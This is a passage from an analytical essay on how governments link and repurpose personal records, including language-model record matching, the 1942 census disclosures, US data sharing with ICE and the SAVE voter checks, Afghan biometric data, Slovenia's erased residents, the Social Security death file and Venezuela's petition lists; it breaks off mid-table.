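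A second check can also shorten the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, it keeps 180,500 targets and 19,980 other people, so 90% of the people on the list are targets. In practice, the two checks often share mistakes. Both may flag a man who has the same name and birthday as a suspect, and a false entry in his file will mislead anyone who reads it.

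If a first search returned two million people, a government might once have given up because investigating them all was too expensive. A poor first search becomes more useful if software can check the results cheaply.

### Language models as record matchers

Language models can read notes and scanned forms. They can also use general knowledge to match records, for example by identifying two spellings as versions of the same name.

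*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for matching records of people, companies and ships from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers. The researchers scored each method against professional analysts' earlier decisions about which records belonged together. They used F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.0%, a smaller open-weight model 98.2%, and the rule-based matcher that had been in everyday use 91.3%.

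These scores make the task look easier than it is. About 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "same" would have scored 87%. A third of the pairs could also be deduced from other matches. The errors on non-matching pairs are more informative. The rule-based matcher wrongly accepted about 62% of them, GPT-4o about 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about 3%, though Claude also missed 8% of the true matches. Most of the rule-based matcher's false matches came from a threshold that its operators deliberately set low, to catch every possible match and have analysts check the results.

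The non-matching pairs in this test were difficult ones, because an index had already removed records with nothing obvious in common. The 4% error rate may therefore not apply to everyone in a national register, where it would be disastrous. One pair was two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The rule-based matcher gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1, although they had different identity numbers and different fathers. The researchers instructed the language models to look for contradictions of this kind.

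The models missed matches between names in different alphabets, such as Latin and Arabic, and sometimes treated a one-day difference in a date as proof that two records belonged to different people. The smaller model took about 70 seconds per pair, too slow to compare every record with every other. A practical system would use an index and Fellegi–Sunter weights for most pairs and give the model the doubtful ones that clerks used to review.

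### Asking databases questions in plain language

Officials can search most government databases only with queries in a formal language such as SQL. To list everyone born abroad who claimed a housing benefit this year, an official needs someone who can write the query and knows which tables to use. "Text-to-SQL" systems write the query from a question in ordinary language. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how early systems filled in fixed templates, while newer ones use language models, sometimes with separate steps to find the right tables, write parts of the query and correct mistakes.

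The best systems score above 90% on an older test called Spider, but the field's test scores deserve some suspicion. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the questions or answers checked in one widely used test and 62.8% in another.

A harder test resembles the situation of a government with separate agencies. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can run queries and programs over many steps, on 104 questions that each required at least two databases. The researchers gave the same item different identifiers in different files, hid facts in free text and garbled some of the entries that linked tables. An agent typically looked through the databases, queried each one, and wrote a program to clean and join the results.

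The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single try. With five tries per question, it got only 70% right at least once. When agents failed, they had usually found the right data but planned or carried out the calculation badly. In one case, a program that searched for "male" also found it inside "female" and recorded the wrong sex. No agent solved any of the patent questions, because their programs could not handle all the ways people had written dates.

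Some failures would be hard for an official to notice. When the researchers stopped telling the agents that identifiers in a set of government spending records were garbled, the agents never discovered the problem, did less checking and returned wrong answers. The lenient scoring also passed any answer that included every correct item, even if it included wrong ones too. In a search for people, a list of the right 50 plus 30 others could have counted as a success.

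Agents are also unreliable at setting up such a system. Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated a real project in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), in which one engineer had spent four months building a text-to-SQL system for a large company. An agent had to train a small model that met targets for accuracy, speed and valid queries. Only two of the eight main runs met all three, and neither matched the engineer's system overall. One run did well on accuracy and speed, but the company's database would have rejected 23 of its 100 test queries.

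A valid query with a mistake in it produces a list that looks fine, without the error message that a rejected query would produce. Newer and better-equipped agents will probably make fewer mistakes. In the same study, one model that had narrowly missed the speed target passed when it ran in different agent software. An official who can tolerate some wrong names can already get a usable list from a system that fails a strict test.

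### The cost of reading ten million files

No study in this area directly compares the cost of clerks and language models, so the following estimate rests on assumptions. Each file contains about 2,000 words. A clerk takes ten minutes to read a file and note the relevant facts, costs $20 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. A language model reads 3,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per file and writes 200. It costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, takes ten seconds per file and can process 1,000 files at once.

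| | Clerks | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per file | $3.33 | $0.008 |
| Cost of ten million files | $33.3 million | $80,000 |
| Time | 926 years of work for one clerk | about 28 hours |

Under these assumptions the model is about 400 times cheaper. It would still be about 40 times cheaper if either its prices were ten times higher or clerks cost only $2 an hour. Scanning paper files would add a large expense if someone had to handle every page, so the saving is greatest for files that are already digital.

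Investigating a case costs more than reading a file. GPT-5.5 cost $484 for 520 attempts at the database questions set by Ma and colleagues, or about 93 cents per attempt. At that rate, an agent doing similar work on ten million cases would cost about $9.3 million. Clerks who spent an hour on each case would cost $200 million.

Checking the model's work would become the largest expense. Having clerks reread 1% of the ten million files would cost about $333,000, four times as much as having the model read all of them. For the 2,188,000 people flagged in the earlier example, having clerks read one file per person would cost about $7.3 million, compared with about $17,500 for the model. An agency that bought the system to save money would be tempted to have a model do the checking too, even though that model might repeat the first system's mistakes.

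### One central database or many connected ones

Governments can make separate files searchable together by copying everything into one central database, or by leaving each agency's records where they are and using software that queries each system and joins the answers. With the second method, a minister can truthfully say that no central database exists.

Gotham, a product of the American company Palantir, makes scattered files in different formats searchable together. Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025) describes how police and other agencies use it to search for people by details as specific as a tattoo or an immigration status. Gotham can cut the time investigators need to check separate systems against one another from weeks to hours or less.

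An official who can search for people who appear in both the immigration file and the benefits file, and get their current addresses, gets the same list whether the records are in one database or three. Where the records were kept makes little difference to the people on that list. The official can also save the results, and after enough searches, or one broad enough search, the saved results amount to a central database.

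Connecting separate files can require little information. The Ministry of Justice, for example, produces a table that shows which records belong to the same person but leaves out names, dates of birth and addresses. The ministry uses it for statistics and restricts access to the personal data. But someone with both the table and access to the original systems could follow one person through all of them. Keeping the files in separate places therefore protects people only if different people also control access to them.

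A thief who breaks into a central database may get everything at once, while separate systems may each need their own break-in. Separate agencies can also refuse a query, limit what it returns or disconnect, but they lose most of that ability if one administrator holds the passwords for all their systems or if they have agreed to answer every query automatically. In 1940 Leif Konstad had time to get rid of Norway's refugee register before the German police came for it. An official whose files are already connected would have to cut the connection before a query runs, and might not learn of the query until afterwards.

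## Opening records to a new purpose

A persecutor cannot use linked files until someone permits the search. Laws, regulations and official promises usually limit what an agency may do with its records, so a government that wants to use them for another purpose has to remove or get around those limits. Two American cases show how this happens, one involving census returns during the Second World War and the other involving tax, health and Social Security records since 2025.

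### Census promises before 1941

In 1910, President Taft promised in a proclamation that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, explain that the census law of the time protected businesses' returns but not individuals'. During the First World War, officials argued that Taft's proclamation did not have the force of law, and used census answers to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

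The practice continued in peacetime. In 1922 the bureau's director, William Mott Steuart, admitted with some discomfort that it regularly gave the tax authorities children's ages to help enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour. Other officials resisted. When a congressional committee threatened to subpoena carmakers' returns in the 1920s, the commissioner of labor statistics, Ethelbert Stewart, is said to have replied that he would burn the returns before handing them over.

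A 1929 census law set confidentiality rules for census respondents (Anderson and Seltzer, 2006). When the United States entered the Second World War, confidentiality was therefore a legal requirement as well as a promise.

### The internment of Japanese Americans

The 1940 census had asked about race, so the Census Bureau could count people of Japanese ancestry wherever they lived. It published its first special table on them on 9 December 1941, two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 it gave the army on the West Coast its counts by census tract, an area that typically has a few thousand residents. On 19 February President Roosevelt signed the order that allowed the army to remove people from military zones.

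Later that month the bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help the army with the removal. Seltzer and Anderson report that the bureau also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. Dedrick and the bureau's director, J. C. Capt, also supported a national population register for military and statistical use, but the proposal failed.

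These maps and tables were mesodata, which suited the army's method. The army divided the coast into 108 districts of roughly 1,000 people each and posted notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district to report for removal. It needed good local counts to draw the districts and arrange enough trains and beds, but it did not need a list of names, because the head of each family came in and registered. The army removed more than 110,000 people this way, about two thirds of them American citizens.

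The bureau could supply all of this without breaking the confidentiality law, which covered individual answers. But even before Congress began to consider changing that law, Capt had indicated that he would ignore it and let defence officials check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans.

In March 1942, Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act set aside the census confidentiality rules and let the commerce secretary, who oversaw the Census Bureau, give individual records to other agencies for use "in connection with the conduct of the war". The bureau had helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The exemption ended when Congress repealed the act in 1947.

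### How long it took to find the names

For decades the Census Bureau denied having released individual records, and in their 2001 survey Seltzer and Anderson found no conclusive evidence that it had. The bureau had apologised in 2000, but only for sharing aggregate data, according to the History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*.

The bureau's own files contained no record of a disclosure. Other agencies' requests had to go through the Commerce Department's chief clerk, so Seltzer and Anderson looked in the clerk's papers. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, they found copies of correspondence there that began with a request from the treasury secretary. In August 1943 the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, wanted a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington for an investigation into reported threats against Roosevelt. The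 bureau took about a week to supply the names and addresses of 79 people, along with details such as age and occupation.

The two researchers presented this evidence in March 2007. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, they concluded that the disclosure was legal under the war powers act, but they wanted the bureau to withdraw its denials.

This discovery doesn't show that the army used census names to carry out the internment, because the people on the list lived on the other side of the country and the removals from the West Coast had ended the year before. There may well have been other releases. Kincannon, who directed the bureau from 2002 to 2008, points to two internal lists from December 1942 that include disclosures of individual demographic records. But the documented harm in the internment came mainly from the block and tract counts.

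### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

Census answers have strong legal protection today, but most of what the American government knows about people comes from administrative records. The main law governing those records is the Privacy Act of 1974. In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) trace the act to the McCarthy and Watergate eras, when officials kept lists of enemies and spied on activists, and to fears that computers would make such abuses worse.

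The act bars a federal agency from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written consent, with a dozen exceptions. For example, an agency can share records with its own staff who need them for their work, with the Census Bureau, with Congress, or with a law enforcement agency whose head asks in writing for a particular record, and it can disclose records under a court order. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

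Under the US Privacy Act, an agency defines its own "routine uses" of records. It publishes a notice, allows 30 days for comments and can then go ahead, unless someone persuades a court that the new use is incompatible with the old one. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most of the people immigration officers are looking for. Stricter laws cover some records, including tax returns and Social Security files.

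### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and to remove internal rules that hindered sharing. It also called for access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, which can be hard to detect when each agency has only its own records. For example, someone who draws the same benefit in two states looks like an ordinary claimant in each.

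The executive order removed agencies' own restrictions but left the Privacy Act and the tax laws in force, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In most of the resulting lawsuits, the administration has argued that those laws already allowed what it wanted to do.

The first dispute was over whether the Department of Government Efficiency, a team the president had created to cut spending, could access the Social Security Administration's files. A lower court largely blocked its access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed its staff to use the files while the case continued. By then, the Social Security Administration had also listed some living immigrants as dead in its files.

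### Tax records

Federal law has treated tax returns as confidential since 1976, with an exception for criminal investigations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give certain information to another agency investigating a crime, but only if the request includes the taxpayer's name and address. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use this exception to ask for the current addresses of people it wanted to deport. The acting head of the IRS resigned over the agreement.

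The government argued that staying in the country after a final removal order can be a crime, so the exception applied. Its opponents replied that ICE could not seriously be conducting criminal investigations of more than a million people. They also pointed out that ICE was seeking addresses under a rule that required it to supply them. For many years, the IRS had encouraged immigrants without legal status to pay tax, on the understanding that it would keep their details confidential.

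In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the IRS about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched about 47,000 of them, or 3.7%. Many of the others may never have filed a return, so the low match rate is not an error rate. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, halted further sharing, and the following February she found that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times. In most of the matched cases, the IRS had given ICE an address although ICE had not properly supplied one first, as the law requires. This requirement protects privacy and also helps confirm identity, because a name with no usable address is much easier to match to the wrong taxpayer.

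Two days before that finding, an appeals court declined to block the agreement itself in a separate case brought by immigrants' groups. Under these rulings, the government may be able to use the exception but must meet its conditions. Meeting them would have ruled out about nine tenths of the disclosures it made.

### Medicaid records and scored addresses

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Immigrants without legal status cannot get full coverage, but the programme pays for their emergency care, and some states cover them with their own money. In July 2025 the agency that runs the programme agreed to let ICE search data on Medicaid's 79 million members, including their addresses and race or ethnicity. ICE had said in 2013 that it would not use information from health insurance applications for immigration enforcement.

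A group of states sued, saying that people would avoid hospitals. Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco blocked the sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. In December, after they had explained the change, he ruled that the law clearly allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, dates of birth and immigration status. For the states that had sued, he continued to block the transfer of health information and of data on citizens and permanent residents. The old policy offered much weaker protection than a statute because the agencies could replace it with a better-reasoned memo.

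ICE has a tool that can use these addresses. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that a system called ELITE, built by Palantir, shows possible targets for deportation on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. The system's data sources include the health department. An ICE officer described the tool in an Oregon court and warned that even an address with a perfect score could be wrong.

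Those accounts give no measured error rate, so readers cannot tell whether 80 of every 100 addresses with a score of 80 are correct. Even a rough score would still save officers a lot of time. Suppose they have one address for each of 10,000 people, 60% of the addresses are correct, and there is time for 5,000 visits. If they chose at random, they would visit about 3,000 correct addresses. If using the score raised the share of correct addresses they visited to 80%, they would visit 4,000, without collecting any new records.

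The map also resembles the block counts of 1942. An officer can choose a neighbourhood because many targets appear to live there, and then question people who were never in the files. Unlike the block counts, ELITE also holds the names, so one tool supplies both mesodata and microdata.

### From checking immigrants to checking voters

SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements programme, is the clearest example of a system that changed purpose. Congress created it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of benefit applicants. States have also used it since 2005 to check the citizenship of some registered voters, as the government notes in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026).

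The old system mostly searched DHS's own immigration files. Officials normally looked up one person at a time and needed an immigration number, so they usually could not use the system to check someone born in the United States. A second executive order in March 2025, on elections, required DHS to help states check their voters and the Social Security Administration to make its records available.

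DHS introduced the new version two months later. The D.C. Circuit, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), describes how it works:

1. A state uploads the names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers of one person or of its whole voter roll.
2. DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration, which compares each item with its own files.
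3. The Social Security Administration returns the results of the comparison, with yes-or-no entries for whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead, and the place of birth if it has one.
4. DHS reports to the state. If it cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the state has to contact the person and ask for proof.

The two agencies still have separate databases, but DHS keeps a copy of data from the exchange. If a state supplies only the last digits of a Social Security number, DHS receives all nine and keeps them. DHS also said in an official notice that it would store what states uploaded and might share it with its other branches for law enforcement, immigration or intelligence work, according to an article by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. A state that checks its voter roll therefore adds to a federal file on its voters, which immigration officers may be able to use.

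DHS published that notice after it had made some of the changes it described. By then SAVE had gained passport and visa data in addition to its link to Social Security data. The department said it also intended to add driver's licence records, which would let states without voters' Social Security numbers search by licence number. It approached Texas about a pilot, but the state's licensing department later said it had no such project under way.

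### Errors in SAVE

Between May 2025 and June 2026, the new version checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about one voter in 2,270. In Texas, it flagged 2,724 of about 18 million voters, or about one in 6,600.

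The government has not published an error rate, and the best partial measure comes from Travis County, Texas. The county's head of voter registration told the court that about 25% of the people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that county officials across Texas found hundreds of flagged voters who had registered through the licensing department, which asks for such proof. DHS also had to correct results it had sent to at least five states, according to Techdirt.

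If a quarter of the people flagged nationally were citizens, about 7,200 citizens would have had to prove their status again. The real figure could be higher, because Travis County's count leaves out citizens who had not shown proof when they registered, or lower, if other counties had fewer naturalised voters. SAVE can be right about nearly all voters and still be wrong about a large share of those it flags, because noncitizens are such a small group that even a low error rate among citizens can produce a large share of the flags.

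The errors mostly affect people born abroad. The Social Security Administration often doesn't learn that someone has become a citizen, and SAVE frequently lacks records for people who became citizens as children when their parents did. The entries were accurate when officials made them, and accurate enough for paying pensions, but they don't reliably show whether someone can vote today.

Voters who are wrongly flagged can keep their registration by answering the letter, but some do not reply. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the trial judge cited evidence of eligible voters who lost their registration this way.

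### The rulings on SAVE

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and others sued in September 2025. They argued that Congress had never authorised a "master database" of citizens, and that the new SAVE violated the Privacy Act and the confidentiality rules for Social Security records. The government replied that federal law requires states to keep accurate voter rolls, and that a 1996 immigration law lets agencies share citizenship information despite any other law.

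In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the new SAVE system, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they faced irreparable harm. On 22 June 2026 she ruled for them on the merits. She wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens" (quoted in Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). Her opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the new SAVE as a centralised federal database of the kind Congress had set out to prevent. DHS's general counsel, James Percival, said it was amazing how hard the left would fight "to stop us from solving problems they insist do not exist".

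The appeals court voted two to one on 4 September to leave her ruling in force. The majority objected that the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing the case, and did not find them strong enough anyway.

Three weeks later the Supreme Court revived the system in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority accepted that the plaintiffs probably had a right to sue, because one of them was a naturalised citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security record still did not show citizenship. But it thought they would probably lose. The 1996 law forbids any official or agency to restrict the exchange of citizenship information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have allowed the exchange, since officials would otherwise have to break one law to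 obey another.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the two other liberal justices, disagreed, arguing that the 1996 law stops officials from blocking the exchange but does not cancel other laws that forbid disclosure. She also criticised the majority for ignoring the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their status before voting.

The majority's argument applies better to a yes-or-no answer about citizenship than to the full Social Security numbers and death records that also pass through the system. The courts may still treat the two kinds of data differently, because the September order is temporary. DHS can use the expanded system until the Supreme Court declines to hear the case or decides it, according to the court's docket for *No. 26A308*.

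### Voter rolls and lists of citizens

Some states gave DHS their voter rolls voluntarily. The Justice Department demanded complete rolls from most of the others, often including partial Social Security and driver's licence numbers, and sued more than twenty that refused. It said it needed the rolls to check that states were removing ineligible voters. The states replied that the Constitution gives them the authority to run elections and that their privacy laws barred them from sharing the data. Federal judges in California, Oregon and Michigan dismissed the first of these suits in early 2026.

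On 31 March 2026, Trump signed another order, directing DHS's citizenship agency and the Social Security Administration to compile a list of adult citizens in each state and send it to state officials at least 60 days before a federal election. According to NPR's *The Trump administration still aims to make state citizenship lists* (2026), the federal government had never before tried to list the country's citizens. Although limited to adult citizens, the result would come closer to a population register than the failed 1942 proposal ever did.

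The order does not require states to use the lists, but it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible people. A lawyer for Protect Democracy, which is opposing the plan in court, told NPR that this gives states a strong incentive to rely on the lists. Officials have to weigh the risk of being investigated for ignoring a correct entry against the harm to a voter if they trust a wrong one.

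In August the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that had blocked key parts of the order in 23 states and Washington, D.C. A separate nationwide block remained in place, according to Democracy Docket's *Jackson slams Supreme Court majority for injecting 'chaos' into midterms*. That block apparently did not stop work on the lists. Soon afterwards, Justice Department lawyers told opposing lawyers in two lawsuits that the government would miss its 4 September deadline and would give them 48 hours' notice before opening a website for state officials. A page reading "Coming Soon" had briefly appeared at the site's address. In late September the project was still under way and faced a new legal challenge.

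In August ICE also asked companies whether they could compile every state's voter rolls and voting histories for fraud investigations. This was a request for information, the step before a contract, so it does not show that ICE has such a file.

### How far the comparison with the 1940s holds

In both periods, the government had collected the records under a limit that it later found inconvenient, and it lifted the limit by legal means. In 1942 Congress passed a new law, citing the war, and that law expired two years after the war ended. The SAVE case depends on a new reading of a 1996 law, which has no end date and which nobody voted on with a search of 65 million voters in mind. Reinterpreting an old law is easier than passing a new one, and the resulting exception doesn't expire when an emergency is over.

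In these cases, people inside the agencies could also affect the outcome, but few of them stopped anything. Capt offered to share more than the law allowed. The acting head of the IRS resigned, but the agency still shared the addresses four months later.

The purposes are much less alike. The army interned people, including citizens, for their ancestry and without charge. The measures since 2025 target people the government believes are in the country illegally or have unlawfully registered to vote, and it has a legitimate interest in enforcing both sets of rules. Citizens have suffered mainly from errors, and most of those wrongly flagged could correct the mistake by sending in a document. The harm to immigrants can be far more serious, since an address from a tax return may lead to detention and deportation.

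Census answers were collected only for statistics, and the government had promised that they would never affect the person who gave them. Tax and benefit files have always had consequences for the people in them, so using them for enforcement departs less from their original purpose. But these files are also more accurate, because people cannot easily avoid giving an employer, a hospital or the tax office their real name and address, while they can lie to a census taker or leave a question blank with little risk.

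Outside scrutiny is much better now. It took 64 years for anyone to prove that the Census Bureau had released 79 names. The current disputes reached court within months, and the lawsuits revealed the match rates, the improper disclosures and how SAVE works. The lawsuits have done less to reverse what had already happened. By the time a judge blocked SAVE, DHS had run tens of millions of voters through it, and a court order against future queries does not by itself erase the results.

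### Biometric records left in Afghanistan

A change of ruler can remove every limit on how a set of records is used at once. This happened when Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, and again when Kabul fell on 15 August 2021 and the Taliban took over the offices of a government that the United States and its allies had spent twenty years equipping.

American forces had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from Afghans since the early years of the war, partly to identify bomb makers and keep insurgents out of the army and police. The Afghan government built its own systems with foreign help. One of them, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that it held about half a million records, covering nearly every member of the army and police. An entry could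 include the names of the recruit's father and grandfather, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit. Anyone looking for a soldier's family could use the same details that helped prove the soldier was real.

The Taliban certainly captured some equipment. Two days after the fall of Kabul, The Intercept reported that they had seized handheld American scanners, which can read a person's irises and fingerprints and compare them with stored records. The main American database was outside Afghanistan, and a captured scanner probably could not reach it. But scanners can also store records themselves. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought several used military devices online and found that one held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

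There is much less evidence about what the Taliban did with the data. In 2016, according to Afghan news reports, Taliban fighters in Kunduz had already stopped buses and used a fingerprint reader to look for members of the security forces. In August 2021 a Taliban commander told the news agency Zenger that his unit was using captured scanners to hunt for people who had worked with the Americans. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the Taliban controlled several of the former government's biometric systems, and interviewed Afghans who described fighters scanning detainees' fingerprints and irises.

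None of these accounts shows how often a scan found a match in the old files. The commander had reason to exaggerate, since people who believe a scanner can identify them may give themselves up or stay at home. A prisoner may also be scanned to build a new database rather than to search an old one.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan documented at least 218 killings of former officials and security force members between the Taliban takeover and June 2023, despite the general amnesty the Taliban had announced. It is unknown how many of the victims the killers found through biometric records. They could also have used personnel files, informers or neighbours who remembered seeing the victims in uniform.

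## Punishing people through their records

Whatever records they used, the Taliban had to find their victims before killing them, but a state can also harm people without looking for them, by changing or flagging the records they depend on. Someone who is removed from the register of residents, or recorded as dead, can lose a job, a pension or a bank account. The victim must then find the right office and persuade officials there to correct the record.

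### Slovenia's erased residents

When Slovenia declared independence from Yugoslavia on 25 June 1991, people who had moved there from other Yugoslav republics were now living in a foreign country. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Kuric v. Slovenia*, they could become Slovenian citizens if they were permanent residents by 23 December 1990, actually lived in Slovenia and applied within six months.

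On 26 February 1992, two months after the citizenship deadline, Slovenian officials deleted those who had not obtained citizenship from the register of permanent residents. The government says it transferred them to a register of foreigners without a residence permit, according to Melbourne Law School's *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia*. Official data from 2009 put their number at 25,671, more than 1% of the population. The authorities did not notify most of them, and people typically found out when they tried to renew a document.

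This needed no police operation. A clerk who looked up one of these people saw a foreigner with no right to be there, and an employer or pension office that asked for proof of residence got the same answer. Mustafa Kurić, a shoemaker born in Bosnia in 1935, had lived in Slovenia since he was 20. According to the Council of Europe's *Kurić and Others v. Slovenia*, he said he was in hospital when he should have applied for citizenship. Officials deleted people for having no citizenship entry, so they treated someone too ill to apply the same as someone who had chosen not to.

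Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled against the erasure, but the government was slow to repair the damage. Kurić and others took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2006. The case summary *Kuric And Others v Slovenia* reports that in June 2012 the court found the interference with the applicants' private and family lives was not "in accordance with the law", because Slovenian law had never clearly regulated the consequences of the erasure. The court's press release, *Grand Chamber judgment Kurić and Others v. Slovenia* (2012), describes "almost 20 years of extreme hardship". The court gave Slovenia a year to set up a compensation scheme for all the erased.

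Kurić was about 56 when officials erased him from the register and about 77 when he won his case. In March 2014 the court awarded each applicant between €29,400 and €72,770, according to the American Society of International Law. About 65 other cases, involving more than 1,000 people, were still pending.

### Living people in the US death file

The US Social Security Administration keeps a record of deaths, the Death Master File, and shares it with other agencies and outside bodies to prevent fraud. In April 2025 it added 6,231 living immigrants to the file. They had entered the country on parole, a temporary permission to stay, and had received Social Security numbers so they could work. The agency later told its inspector general that the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, had ordered the change after DHS reported that their parole had ended, according to a letter from the SSA Office of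 the Inspector General (2025).

A White House official told the news site Axios that these people were on the FBI's terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, as *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reports. The explainer *Social Security lists thousands of living immigrants as dead* notes that the administration gave no evidence for this claim. The White House began calling the death file the "Ineligible Master File".

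When a living person is added to the file, banks immediately freeze their accounts and credit cards, their benefits stop, and they can no longer work legally, according to Jeremiah Schofield, a senior executive at the agency at the time. In his account, which Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published in June 2026, Schofield says that he and another official warned that the step would be devastating and illegal, but that the agency went ahead.

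The victims had to prove that they were alive, usually by going to a Social Security office. Nearly three dozen had succeeded by 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). That was less than 1% of the people on the list. The agency reversed the other entries in early June. From 23 June it marked the same people as having no current immigration status and listed them as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers. If DHS was right about the parole, the new entries were accurate, but they could cause some of the same problems.

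By then DHS had sent a second list, with 2.7 million names. Schofield says he refused to mark these people as dead, and that the agency's lawyers had advised that doing so was illegal. His superior telephoned Jon Koval, who had worked at the agency for the Department of Government Efficiency, to ask what the list was for. According to Schofield, who was listening, Koval said that either the hardship would drive people to leave the country, or they would go to a Social Security office to complain and staff there would send them to DHS to be detained, and that DHS would welcome either outcome. If this account is accurate, the plan relied in part on people appealing.

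The agency says it never added the second list. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress in June 2026 that it had not added living people to the file since he took office, as FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports. Schofield also believes nobody had carried out the plan before he retired in October 2025. It is unclear who stopped it. Staff refusal cannot be the whole explanation, since the agency had overruled objections to the first list and, according to the Washington Post, dismissed a senior executive who made them. The size of the second list probably doesn't explain it either, because marking 2.7 million people as dead is technically much the same job as marking 6,231.

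The agency has since changed far more records for ordinary reasons. In October 2026 it announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, according to *Social Security Administration Corrects Nearly 15% of Active Social Security Numbers* (2026). Nearly all of these people are presumably dead, but if one entry in a thousand were wrong, 17,000 living people would be in the file, almost three times as many as in April 2025.

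The agency also used SAVE, the DHS system that now checks voters' citizenship, to fill in about 25 million missing citizenship entries. This should help naturalised citizens whose Social Security records were out of date. But SAVE checks voters against Social Security records, so a mistake in one agency's files can now spread to the other's and look like independent confirmation.

### Venezuela's petition signers

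Venezuela's records of petition signers were mostly accurate, and they caused harm because of who could read them. Opponents of President Hugo Chávez ran three petitions for a vote on removing him. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third between 28 November and 1 December 2003, at stations supervised by the electoral council. Signers had to give their name, identity number and fingerprint. Chávez had warned on television that their names would be "registered for history", and a billboard in Caracas carried the message that people's votes were secret but their signatures were not.

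Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, put the signers' names on his website, supposedly so that people could check whether anyone had forged their signature. Chávez had ordered him to publish the list, according to ESCR-Net's *San Miguel Sosa y otras vs. Venezuela* (2018). In spring 2004 the third petition also became part of a software program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user typed in an identity number and saw the person's name, birth date and address, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in several government social programmes. Whoever made it had therefore also linked the voter list to benefit records. After Chávez won the recall vote that August, copies of Maisanta spread throughout the public sector.

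*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) used the program's own data to compare the earnings and employment of signers and non-signers before and after 2004. The researchers matched voters to respondents in Venezuela's household survey by district, date of birth and sex. Maisanta did not record sex, so they inferred it from first names. They matched 145,937 people. An earlier version of the study (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) explains the method in detail.

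The gap between signers and non-signers had been stable from 1997 to 2004, so signers were not simply people whose careers were already going badly. In 2005–06 signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to non-signers' earnings, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points (1.5 in the 2009 version). Non-signers in the same kinds of occupations and industries had no clear loss, so a general slump in those jobs is an unlikely explanation.

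The earlier version also separates people by which petition they signed. The figures below show how each group's earnings changed from the 1997–2002 baseline, relative to non-signers. They are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Petition signed | 2003–04 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
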